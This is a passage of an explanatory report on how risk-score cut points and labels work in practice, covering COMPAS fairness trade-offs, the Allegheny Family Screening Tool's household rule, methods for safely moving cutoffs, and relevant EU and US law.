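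Among people labeled medium or high, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended, so the merged label meant much the same thing for both groups. This is compatible with the gap in false positives because the recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that a single cutoff for everyone gives the best overall result under their measure of benefits and drawbacks. Equal false-positive rates generally require separate cutoffs, such as detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. An agency therefore has to choose which kind of equality it wants before an auditor can check whether it has achieved it.

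The labels corresponded to different reoffending rates for men and women. Within two years, 61 percent of men labeled "high" reoffended, compared with 48 percent of women with the same label. Broward County did not use the separate test for women that the developer offered. The tool also ranked defendants slightly less accurately with three tiers than with the ten-point score, ordering 63.6 percent of pairs correctly instead of 66.4 percent.

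ProPublica's own records have flaws. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a significant problem in how ProPublica assembled the two-year data, so the exact rates need some caution. The 2016 version of ProPublica's write-up, by Larson, Mattu and colleagues, describes scores of 1 to 3 as "low", while the current page gives 1 to 4. The error counts are identical in both, so only the description seems to have changed, but anyone repeating the audit would have to work out which cutoff to use.

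### Twenty scores and one household label in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* summarizes a 2023 audit of the tool by Gerchick and colleagues. The tool estimates the chance that the county will put a child in foster care within two years. It then converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, so that each score covers about 5 percent of the children in the developers' test data.

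A score of 20 therefore means that a child is in the top twentieth, but fewer than half of the children with that score were later removed from their homes.

The call screener doesn't see a score for each child. The highest score in the household determines what appears on the screen:

- **High-risk protocol:** at least one person scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16. The county must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule.
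- **Low-risk protocol:** everyone scores 12 or less and every child is at least 7. The tool recommends against an investigation.
- **No protocol:** all other households. The screener decides.

In the audit's example, a report concerns a 5-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings have scores of 10 and 18. The whole family goes into the high-risk protocol because of the oldest child, who is 15.

This rule makes high labels much more common. If 15 percent of children score 18 or more and siblings' scores are unrelated, a family with three children has a 39 percent chance of having at least one such child. Siblings' scores are surely related, so the real increase is smaller. Gerchick and colleagues found that individual scores were distributed similarly for Black and non-Black families, except at the two ends of the scale. But under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households would have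 been in the high-risk protocol, compared with 20 percent of other households. Larger families don't explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

The developers had mostly tested how well the tool predicted outcomes for individual children. When Gerchick and colleagues tested it on whole households, which is how the county uses it, they sometimes found lower accuracy and larger racial gaps. Labels can also change with little effect on overall accuracy. Removing data on juvenile probation lowered a standard measure of accuracy only from 0.739 to 0.737, but it cut the share of high-risk labels among families with a probation record by more than 10 percent.

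These figures come from reports made between 2010 and 2014, before the county had the tool. The ACLU of Florida says only that the household rule "could have" created unequal results. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that racial disparities in screening decisions fell after the county adopted the tool. Two of those researchers helped develop it, but their study has the advantage of measuring real decisions.

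The findings are compatible, because the tool may have improved on screeners' unaided judgment while still producing a wider gap than individual scores would have. Screeners may also have corrected for the labels, since an earlier study cited in the audit found that their overrides reduced disparities compared with following the tool strictly. A trial could isolate the effect of the rule by showing some screeners each child's score and others the household label.

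The county also shows why a version log is needed. It changed the protocols several times, and published accounts disagree about the cut points. The ACLU of Florida puts the low-risk line below 11. A household of older children with a top score of 12 would therefore get the low-risk label under the version in the audit but not under the version the ACLU describes.

### Moving a cut point without seeing the alternative

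An audit may show that a cutoff is in the wrong place without showing where to move it. If a tool flags everyone with four or more points, nobody has seen what happens when a judge gets an unflagged report on someone with five.

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) propose replacing a rule only if the new one should do at least as well in the worst case that fits the data. They applied the method to the PSA's violence flag, using 1,891 cases before one judge in the randomized Dane County trial.

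The method measures what follows from the label as a whole, including the judge's decision. It therefore doesn't need to guess what each jailed defendant would have done if released. It works in three steps:

1. Measure how showing the assessment affects violent crime at each number of points. For people with four or more points, the assessment includes a flag.
2. Assume that the effect of each type of assessment changes only gradually from one number of points to the next. This gives a range of possible effects where nobody has seen the alternative.
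3. Calculate the worst result for each possible cut point, and choose the cut point whose worst result is best. The current one is always among the options.

Suppose an unflagged assessment has no effect on violent crime at three points, and each additional point can change the effect by at most 1 percentage point. At five points, an unflagged assessment could then raise violent crime by at most 2 percentage points. If the flag prevents nothing at five points, removing it from 100 people with that score would lead to at most two more violent crimes. Removing the flags is worthwhile if the agency considers a violent crime less than 50 times as bad as a flag.

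With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the cut point could safely rise from four points to six if a violent crime is at most seven times as bad as a flag. That would remove 95 percent of the flags. The main reason is that above four points, showing the assessment raised the use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points, but at five points it did not reduce violent crime by a corresponding amount. If the agency considers a violent crime much worse than that, the method keeps the cut point at four. Under one middle assumption about how gradually effects change, this happens when a violent crime is considered about 13 times as bad as a flag.

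The researchers judged whether a change was safe at an 80 percent confidence level, which allows up to about a one-in-five chance of choosing a worse rule even if the assumptions hold. They also counted the burden of a flag but not of the jail time that might follow. When they included the burden of the judge's decisions, the results were too uncertain to support any change.

The method could not improve the two six-point scores or the full grid of recommendations. These have so many levels that some levels apply to only a few combinations of facts, which leaves little to compare. An agency that creates more tiers than it needs may therefore make its mistakes harder to correct.

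Differences between places can supply some of the missing evidence. If one county starts monitoring at a score of 40 and another at 60, the second county shows what happens to unmonitored people who score 50. Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai (2022), in *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs*, use such differences to look for better cutoffs. They assume that the gap in outcomes between places changes only gradually with the score, and they consider only cutoffs within the existing range. In a Colombian student loan program whose regions had different cutoffs, the estimated gains in college enrollment were small. The method fails if people change their behavior in response to a new cutoff.

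Platforms and other organizations that can run experiments have an easier task. Cho, Pop and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, describe in *CSPI-MT* (2024) a method that adopts a new threshold only if it beats the old one with a probability chosen in advance.

### What the law requires

In the EU, a score can count as a decision even if somebody else acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". EU data protection law prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the law requires safeguards, which usually include the right to human review and to contest the result.

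Records of overrides could therefore become legal evidence. If lenders refuse almost everyone below a certain score, the company that produced the score will struggle to argue that the lenders made the real decision. A separate EU directive with a similar rule covers police and criminal courts.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a "high-risk" category that includes many systems for credit scoring, emergency triage, policing, immigration and the courts. Developers of these systems must manage risks, build in record-keeping and ensure people can oversee and override the output. Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Agencies should check which date applies to their system.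 Since February 2025, the Act has also banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime.

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets conditions that Congress set in 2016. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and do not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, and it is now more willing to leave software unregulated if it gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. The number of options a product presents can therefore affect how the agency treats it. The exemption covers advice to professionals, so a triage chatbot for patients would need another ground for avoiding regulation.

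None of these rules specifically requires an organization to show that its cut points suit the responses they trigger. A tool could keep good logs, allow overrides and explain its advice, and still lead to ankle monitors for the 150 people who don't need them.
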